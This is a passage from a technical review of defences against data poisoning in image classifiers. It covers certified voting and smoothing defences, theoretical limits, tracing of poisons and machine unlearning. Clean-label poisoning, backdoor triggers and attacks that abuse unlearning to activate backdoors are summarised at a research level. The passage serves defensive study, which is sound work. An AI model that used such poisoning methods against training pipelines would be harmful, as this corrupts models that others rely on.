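DPA's certificate has to assume that every poison reaches a network that votes "frog" and turns it into one that votes "ship". *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes that assumption less pessimistic. It splits the data into $kd$ smaller parts and copies each part into $d$ of $kd$ overlapping training sets, each of which trains one network. A network still trains on $1/k$ of the data on average, and an image still reaches $1/k$ of the networks. But each image now reaches $d$ networks instead of one, and some of them probably vote "ship" already, so the attacker gains nothing by poisoning those.

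Suppose 32 networks train on the same image, and on a test image 20 of them vote "frog", eight vote "ship" and four vote for something else. Switching a "frog" vote to "ship" narrows the gap between the two classes by two, and switching one of the other four votes to "ship" narrows it by one. Poisoning the training image can therefore narrow the gap by at most $2\times20+4=44$ votes. If all 32 networks had voted "frog", the limit would be 64.

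The improvement on CIFAR-10 is real but small. Here $d$ is 32 for $k=50$ and 16 for $k=250$:

| Altered images | DPA, $k=50$ | Finite Aggregation, $k=50$ | DPA, $k=250$ | Finite Aggregation, $k=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| 25 | none | none | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The percentages are certified accuracy. Clean accuracy hardly changes, but reaching 50.3% took 1,600 networks instead of 50, which is about 40 hours on one GPU at the speed Levine and Feizi reported.

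*Run-Off Election* (2023) keeps DPA's networks but adds a second round of voting. The first round is the usual vote. In the second, every network votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. Suppose the first round gives "frog" 24 votes, "ship" 16 and other classes ten. The gap of eight would make the prediction safe against four changes. If eight of the ten remaining networks score frog above ship, the second round ends 32 to 18, and frog's lead in that round can withstand seven changes. The full certificate also has to rule out poisons that change which classes reach the second round.

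According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting defences protect against attacks with or without a trigger, as long as the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data.

### Why a 1% attack is out of reach

Most published attacks poison 1% of the training set. To certify a prediction against $m$ altered images, DPA has to withstand $2m$ changes, so it needs at least $4m$ networks. If $m$ is 1% of the data, each network trains on at most 25 images, however large the dataset is, and the networks have to be nearly unanimous. For CIFAR-10, that means 2,000 networks, each trained on two or three images per class. The same limit applies to Bullseye Polytope's original setting, which has five poisons among 500 images.

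25 photographs are too few to train a useful classifier from scratch, but they might be enough for a linear classifier on top of a good pretrained extractor. DPA's proof covers this case if the extractor is fixed and the attacker had no influence on it, which is the setting Bullseye Polytope was designed for. Levine and Feizi tested something similar as a defence against wrong labels. They trained an extractor on all the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each of 1,000 parts containing 50 labelled images. The classifiers' vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it could withstand 392 wrong labels.

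That version assumes the images are unaltered, so its guarantee does not cover a clean-label attacker, who alters images and could corrupt the extractor. Pretraining the extractor on separate, trusted images would avoid this problem. If that extractor worked as well as the one in the experiment, half of the test images would be safe from 196 altered training images, or 0.4% of the training set. None of these papers tests such an extractor, and the estimate is probably optimistic because the experiment's extractor was trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

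### Limiting the size of the changes instead

DPA allows a poison to be anything, even though a clean-label attacker can change each pixel only slightly. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses that restriction by adapting *randomised smoothing*, a standard way to certify predictions against adversarial examples. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a test image and takes the majority label. If large random changes hardly ever affect the label, a much smaller change cannot overturn the majority, even if an attacker chooses it.

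Hong and colleagues add the noise to the training data:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Remove the noise with a ready-made diffusion model.
3. Train a network on the result and record the label it gives the target.
4. Repeat thousands of times with new noise, and output the most common label.

To see why this gives a guarantee, imagine all the pixels of the training set written out as one long vector. Poisoning moves this vector by some distance $R$. Adding noise turns the clean and poisoned vectors into two clouds of possible datasets, and if $R$ is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that no later step can reliably tell them apart. Denoising and training are both later steps. If a share $p$ of the networks gives the winning label on one cloud, then on the other the share is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative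 normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$R<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, with σ = 0.25 and $p=0.99$, the label is safe for any $R$ below about 0.58. In practice $p$ is a cautious estimate from a finite number of networks, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

This approach needs far more computing than DPA. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at only 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one GPU. The same networks can certify every test image.

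#### What the budget covers

$R$ measures the changes to the whole training set, so the guarantee is very weak. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every value of one CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps moves the vector by $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$. Changing 500 images that much moves it by $\sqrt{500}\times1.74\approx39$. Even if all 10,000 networks agreed, the certificate would reach only about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence. Covering 500 poisons would therefore require noise with a σ of about 12, twelve times the difference between black and white. Hong and colleagues used σ values up to 1, and clean accuracy already fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased.

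The guarantee is described as covering changes of 2 brightness steps. Changes of that size amount to a distance of 0.43 for one image but 9.7 for 500, so the guarantee holds for a single poisoned image but not for the attacks tested.

They also suggest training for the first few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images, which raised accuracy slightly in most tests. The proof requires noise on everything the network learns from, so the guarantee no longer holds, although they write that it does.

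A single network trained on denoised images has no certificate, but often resists attacks well. With 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a known extractor, mild denoising (σ = 0.1) reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On TinyImageNet, the success rate stayed at 100% with the same setting. Hong and colleagues call the gap between what they can certify and what attacks achieve "extremely large". They argue that either the proof understates the defence's strength or attackers have not yet found the best poisons. In the second case, the good test results may not last.

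### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent certificate assumes limits on both the number of poisons and the size of each change. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each network on a small random sample of the data and add noise to that sample. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisons and each network trains on 100 images. Each sample then contains one poison on average, so the noise has to mask about one poison instead of 500, and σ can be about 22 times smaller.

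Despite its title, the paper also certifies robustness to clean-label attacks without a trigger, and tests this on MNIST. When each poison could move by a distance of 1, adding noise gave much larger certificates than sampling alone. At a distance of 2, the advantage almost disappeared. A change of 8 steps at every pixel is a distance of 0.88 for an MNIST digit, where the noise helps, but 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Too much noise makes the images unrecognisable, and sampling alone then works better. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

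Two other recent methods analyse the training process instead of taking a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes the range of weights that training could reach under any permitted poisoning. It handles attackers who make limited changes to existing data, as in a clean-label attack, and attackers who insert any data they like. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies unmodified training. Its method is sound (it never certifies an unsafe prediction) and complete (it certifies every safe one). Both methods cover attacks without a trigger, because they bound how much changes to the training data can affect a prediction.

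However, exact answers can require a lot of computation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many labels an attacker who can change only labels must change to get one chosen, unaltered test point misclassified. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so there is probably no efficient method that always solves it exactly, and it computes upper and lower bounds instead. In one case, changing two labels among thousands was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. These attacks have no trigger, but they rely on wrong labels, which a clean-label attacker avoids, so the bounds do not apply to Bullseye Polytope.

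### When is learning under clean-label attack possible at all?

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) asked whether enough clean data can protect a learner from clean-label attacks. Their attacker sees the training set and the target, and may add any number of correctly labelled examples, but cannot alter or remove existing ones. The *attackable rate* is the probability that such an attacker can get a randomly drawn test example misclassified. They call a problem learnable if some learner can bring this rate as close to zero as desired, given enough clean data. Whether more clean data provides this protection depends on both the problem and the learner.

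Intervals on a line are an easy case. Suppose the true rule is that numbers from 0.2 to 0.6 are positive, and the training set contains positive examples at 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55. A cautious learner predicts the smallest interval that contains them, 0.25 to 0.55. Any correctly labelled positive that the attacker adds must lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so it can only widen the prediction towards the true interval, which never causes new mistakes.

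With a different learner on the same problem, the attacker can force an error on any target that is not already in the training set. Suppose every number is truly negative, and the learner labels the longest interval that contains no negative example as positive. The attacker can add correctly labelled negatives to the other gaps until the gap around the target is the longest. The learner then labels the target positive.

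No defence can be proved to hold for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions if the data can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Blum and colleagues' proof for three dimensions puts the data on a sphere. The true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the clean examples lie on that circle and are positive. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the target, and places correctly labelled negative examples on it. The learner cannot determine which circle marks the true boundary, so it will mislabel the target half the time, however much clean data it has.

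If the data keep a minimum distance from the boundary, learning becomes possible, but the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At the distance set by Blum and colleagues' margin of 1/8, their bound implies that some datasets with 2,048 features would need more than 4.5 million clean examples to bring the attackable rate down to 1%. A support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, can need more than a million even if the attacker adds only one poisoned example. Real feature vectors are less difficult than these constructed cases.

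The theory also does not cover the main technique of the polytope attacks, because it assumes that some classifier of the permitted kind labels everything correctly, including the poisons and the target. Convex Polytope's guarantee implies that no linear classifier can do this when the target lies inside the poisons' convex hull.

The results are more encouraging when the number of poisons is limited. If the attacker can add at most $t$, Blum and colleagues split the data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote. For the vote to be wrong, at least $5t+1$ models must be wrong, and at most $t$ of them trained on poisons. At least $4t+1$ models trained only on clean data must therefore make the same mistake, which is rare if each block is large enough. The data needed grows almost in proportion to $t$, and Blum and colleagues proved that for some problems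 no learner can do much better.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a similar limit for individual test images. If even the best learner needs $n$ clean training images to classify the target, then under the conjecture no defence can withstand more than roughly $N/n$ poisons among $N$ training images. The reasoning is that with more poisons, a random sample of $n$ images would usually contain at least one, so a learner could not count on getting the clean images it needs.

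The paper proves the conjecture for several simplified problems. In the easiest, a perfect extractor has already grouped the images by class, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which group. With $c$ classes this takes about $c$ examples, and an attacker has to poison about $1/c$ of the data. In the hardest, the images have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each one. With $M$ possible images, it needs about $M$ examples, and poisoning $1/M$ of the data is enough. The paper also proves the same relationship for classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds of points.

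If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. It can divide the data into about $N/n$ parts of $n$ images, each just large enough to train a network to classify the target, and the number of changes it withstands is proportional to the number of parts. Improving it would then require networks that learn from less data. Better augmentation let the networks in DPA reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half as many images, so twice as many networks could vote, and the number of changes withstood roughly doubled. On the traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

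The conjecture is about a stronger attacker than the one in Bullseye Polytope, one who can remove images as well as insert them and can give them any label. It therefore does not rule out a defence that tolerates more than $N/n$ poisons by exploiting the limits on clean-label attacks, as Rose and Oprea have begun to do.

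## After a misclassification is discovered, can the poisons be traced and their effect undone?

A defender who has seen the attack succeed can probably find most of the poisons. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traced about 97% of Bullseye Polytope's (BP) poisons and rarely flagged a clean image. Retraining without the traced images should then stop the attack, because BP fails once it loses most of its poisons. Methods that adjust the existing model instead of retraining it need less computation, but they have mostly failed against gradient matching, and nobody appears to have tried them on BP.

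### What the defender gains from knowing the target

When filtering the training set, a defender looks for images that seem out of place without knowing which test image the attacker chose. Once the model has misclassified a particular image, such as a frog as a ship, the defender can check whether it would still make that mistake if it were trained without a given group of images.

In the earlier example, 500 poisons each add 1 to the frog's "ship" score, and "ship" leads by 30. Removing clean images that contribute 100 to the "frog" score raises the lead to 130, which makes the wrong label more likely. Removing 200 poisons instead puts "ship" 170 behind "frog".

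Testing images one at a time would reveal little, since each poison changes the lead by only 1. Shan and colleagues tried an *influence function* on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10. This standard method estimates how much each training image contributed to a prediction. Its precision (the share of flagged images that are poisons) and recall (the share of poisons it flags) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, it had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Shan and colleagues therefore test images in groups.

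### Clustering and pruning

The method needs the trained model, all its training data, and the target with its wrong label. It works like this:

1. **Describe each training image by its effect on the model.** Compute the gradient of the last layer's weights when the image's label is replaced by equal probabilities for every class, which stand for having learned nothing from it.
2. **Split the images into two clusters** with similar gradients.
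3. **Test each cluster.** Adjust the model to remove the cluster's influence, then check the target again. Set the cluster aside as innocent if the wrong label has become no less likely:

$$\ell(F^-(x_t),y_p)\le \ell(F(x_t),y_p)$$

4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** on the remaining images until no more can be set aside. Those left are the suspected poisons.

Here $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ is the adjusted one, and the loss $\ell$ is lower when the model gives the target $x_t$ a higher probability of belonging to the poison class $y_p$. Retraining for every test would be slow, so Shan and colleagues instead fine-tune the model until it assigns equal probability to every class for the cluster's images but still labels the other images correctly.

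The gradient in step 1 suits polytope attacks well. For the weights of class $c$, it is

$$\Big(p_c-\frac1C\Big)\,\phi(x)$$

where $p_c$ is the model's probability for that class and $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and a confident model, a clean ship's gradient for the "ship" weights is about 0.9 times a ship-like vector. A clean frog's gradient for the "frog" weights is about 0.9 times a frog-like vector. A poison combines the two, with a frog-like vector in the "ship" weights, so it matches neither group.

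In Shan and colleagues' plots, BP's poisons lay in the gaps between clean clusters, closer to the clean images than a backdoor's poisons were. Tracing them took 10.7 rounds on average, compared with 3.2 for the backdoor's. The test still clearly distinguished poisoned clusters from innocent ones. On CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong label was 0.61, equivalent to a probability of about 54%. Removing an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.39 (about 68%), while removing a poisoned cluster raised it to 8.81 (about 0.015%).

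Shan and colleagues also prove that a version of the test works under idealised training. The proof assumes that the misclassified input comes from the same distribution as the poisons, which fits a backdoor attack because both carry the trigger. The assumption doesn't fit a BP attack, where the target is an unaltered frog and the poisons are altered ships, so the evidence that BP poisons can be traced comes from the experiments.

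### How accurate is the tracing?

The experiments covered BP and gradient matching, with 1,000 successful attacks in each setting. In the BP attacks, the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor. The last two columns show how Deep k-NN, the neighbour-vote filter, performed on the same attacks.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Minutes | Deep k-NN precision | Deep k-NN recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
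| BP, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 | 36.1% | 74.3% |
| BP, ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 | 57.9% | 79.6% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 | 49.3% | 53.9% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 | 53.5% | 47.2% |

The poisons that tracing missed may have done little harm. When Shan and colleagues raised BP's perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.09, the attack's success rate rose from 29.2% to 97.6%, and tracing's recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%. They infer that the missed poisons never got close to their intended place in feature space.

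The number of poisons is less clear. The paper gives BP's poison fraction as 0.01%, which is five images in CIFAR-10 and about 128 in ImageNet. If that is right, five poisons among 50,000 images succeeded 86.1% of the time with a budget of 0.03. This is hard to reconcile with *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, where a BP attack with 500 poisons needed about 450 of them. The paper also gives a fraction of 1% for gradient matching on ImageNet. That is about ten times as many images as one class contains, so it cannot be right for poisons that all come from one class.

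The ImageNet experiment used BP on a dataset of more than a million images, a scale that other BP studies have not reached. But Shan and colleagues traced only successful attacks and did not report BP's success rate on ImageNet.

### Attackers who expect an investigation

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the tracing worked and could read all the training data. They tested two ways of hiding BP's poisons, and both ruined the attack before they defeated the tracing. The first moved the poisons' gradients closer to those of clean images. When the attack's success rate had fallen from 86.1% to 19.7%, tracing still had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 94.8%. The second added altered clean images to fill the gap between poisons and clean data. Adding five of these images cut the success rate to 35.5%, and adding 20 cut it to zero.

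An attacker might do better by framing an innocent supplier, causing a misclassification that investigators would trace to that supplier's images. Shan and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. They advise having a person confirm the result before anyone assigns blame, and note that finding the culprit requires trustworthy records of where each image came from.

The same procedure can help a defender decide whether to investigate a mistake. If removing either of the first two clusters makes the wrong label less likely, the method rules out poisoning as the cause. It correctly ruled out poisoning for 100 ordinary errors on each of five datasets and for a range of adversarial examples.

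### Finding the poisons that matter most

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes influence functions more selective. The method computes every training image's influence on the target's wrong label, then gives the target a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recomputes the influence. A poison's influence should drop sharply, because the attacker crafted it for the original image and label. The method flags images whose influence drops this way under nearly every such change.

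Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 97 of the 500 poisons (19.4%), along with roughly 2,800 clean images, for a precision of 3.3%. Yet retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, while removing the other 80.6% of the poisons instead left it at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect, which agrees with the earlier finding that 8% of gradient matching's poisons can be enough for the attack to succeed.

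Their comparison does not isolate the effect of those poisons, because the first retraining also left out the 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped the attack, while the second left out only poisons. The results are averages over only three runs. Li and colleagues did not test BP or compare their method with Poison Forensics, which found far more of the gradient-matching poisons.

Researchers have since extended tracing to other systems, including federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the malicious participants. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), such methods typically need gradients saved during training, but Poison Forensics does not.

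### Can the existing model unlearn the poisons?

*Machine unlearning* adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 750 gradient-matching poisons. They gave each method the complete list of poisons and up to 10% of the original training compute.

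Three of the methods continue training on the clean images. One does only that, one adds noise, and one updates only the last three layers. A fourth method retrains the last three layers from scratch. *Gradient ascent* raises the model's loss on the poisons, and two other methods combine a similar step with training on the clean images. The eighth shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poisons than for the other images.

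None of the methods tested matched full retraining. Continued training without noise and retraining the last layers generally preserved accuracy but removed little or none of the attack's effect. Gradient ascent removed some of it, but accuracy fell by well over ten points. The comparison is based only on the targets where the original attack had worked, about 30 of the 100.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. The first is that poisons move the weights much further than the same number of random clean images do, too far for a short unlearning run to move them back. The second is that poisons move the weights in directions that training on clean images cannot reverse. In a linear model, each training step changes the weights by multiples of the training images' feature vectors. If every clean vector has a zero in its second coordinate, and the poisons have moved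 the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 3), further training on clean images will never change the 3. Experiments with linear and logistic regression supported both ideas, but these models are much simpler than the networks in the main test.

Li and colleagues had more success with continued training than Pawelczyk and colleagues did. Once they had removed the images they flagged, it worked about as well as retraining. The two studies used different settings, and Li and colleagues had also removed thousands of clean images, so it is unclear which difference explains the better result.

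The fine-tuning step in Poison Forensics is another possible remedy. Whenever it removed a poisoned cluster, it made BP's wrong label very unlikely. Shan and colleagues used the step only as a test and do not report the adjusted model's accuracy, so it may not be a usable repair.

### When the defender knows only some of the poisons

Even full retraining can fail if enough poisons stay in the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 paper by Goel and colleagues, manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining did not remove the effect even when the defender knew 80% of the manipulated examples. The weight-shrinking method removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10%. *Potion*, by Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), improved that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, again on attacks with triggers.

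BP may be easier than these backdoors to stop by partial retraining, since losing a tenth of its poisons can defeat it. Nobody appears to have tested this with traced poisons.

Later work has not solved this problem. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, found that the methods' success against wrong labels and backdoors depended heavily on the attack and its settings. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as deteriorating rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

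Attackers can also exploit unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, describes poisons that increase the error of a certified unlearning method until it has to retrain the model, so it no longer saves computation. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker plants a weak signal during training and then activates a backdoor by having the model unlearn clean images.

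### What the remedies cost

Retraining takes little compute in BP's main setting, because the extractor is frozen and only a new linear classifier has to be fitted. There is therefore little reason to risk an unlearning method that may leave the attack in place.

Retraining is still practical for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Tracing a gradient-matching attack took 21 minutes on one older GPU, while a full training run with the Friendly Noise defence took 37 minutes in Liu and colleagues' tests, though probably on different hardware.

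Unlearning would save much more time on large models. If training takes 48 hours and tracing takes three, tracing and retraining take 51 hours. Replacing retraining with an unlearning run limited to 10% of the training time would cut the total to about eight hours. So far, however, there is no assurance that unlearning removes the attack.

A defender could also filter the whole dataset and retrain instead of tracing the poisons. *SAGE* scans 50,000 images in four minutes once its extractor is ready, but it needs a few known poisons to start from.

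### Using traced poisons to find others

Tracing can supply those examples. At Poison Forensics' precision on BP, two traced images picked at random would both be poisons about 97% of the time. At *Delta-Influence*'s precision on gradient matching, both would be poisons only about 0.1% of the time, so an expert would have to check the images first.

The images that tracing rules out as poisons can serve as the filter's clean examples. If tracing misses 3% of 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a random sample of 20 of the ruled-out images has less than a 1% chance of including a poison.

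The filter would still be useful after accurate tracing, because Poison Forensics looks only for the poisons behind one observed mistake. The same attacker may have planted others for a different target, or may send more in the next batch of data. SAGE flags images that resemble known poisons, whatever their target, so it might catch these too.

A known poison helps some tracing methods more than others. When Li and colleagues started their influence tracing from a poison instead of the target, it found only 8.4% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. SAGE avoids this problem by comparing the images themselves instead of their influence on one another. No published test appears to combine tracing with the filter.
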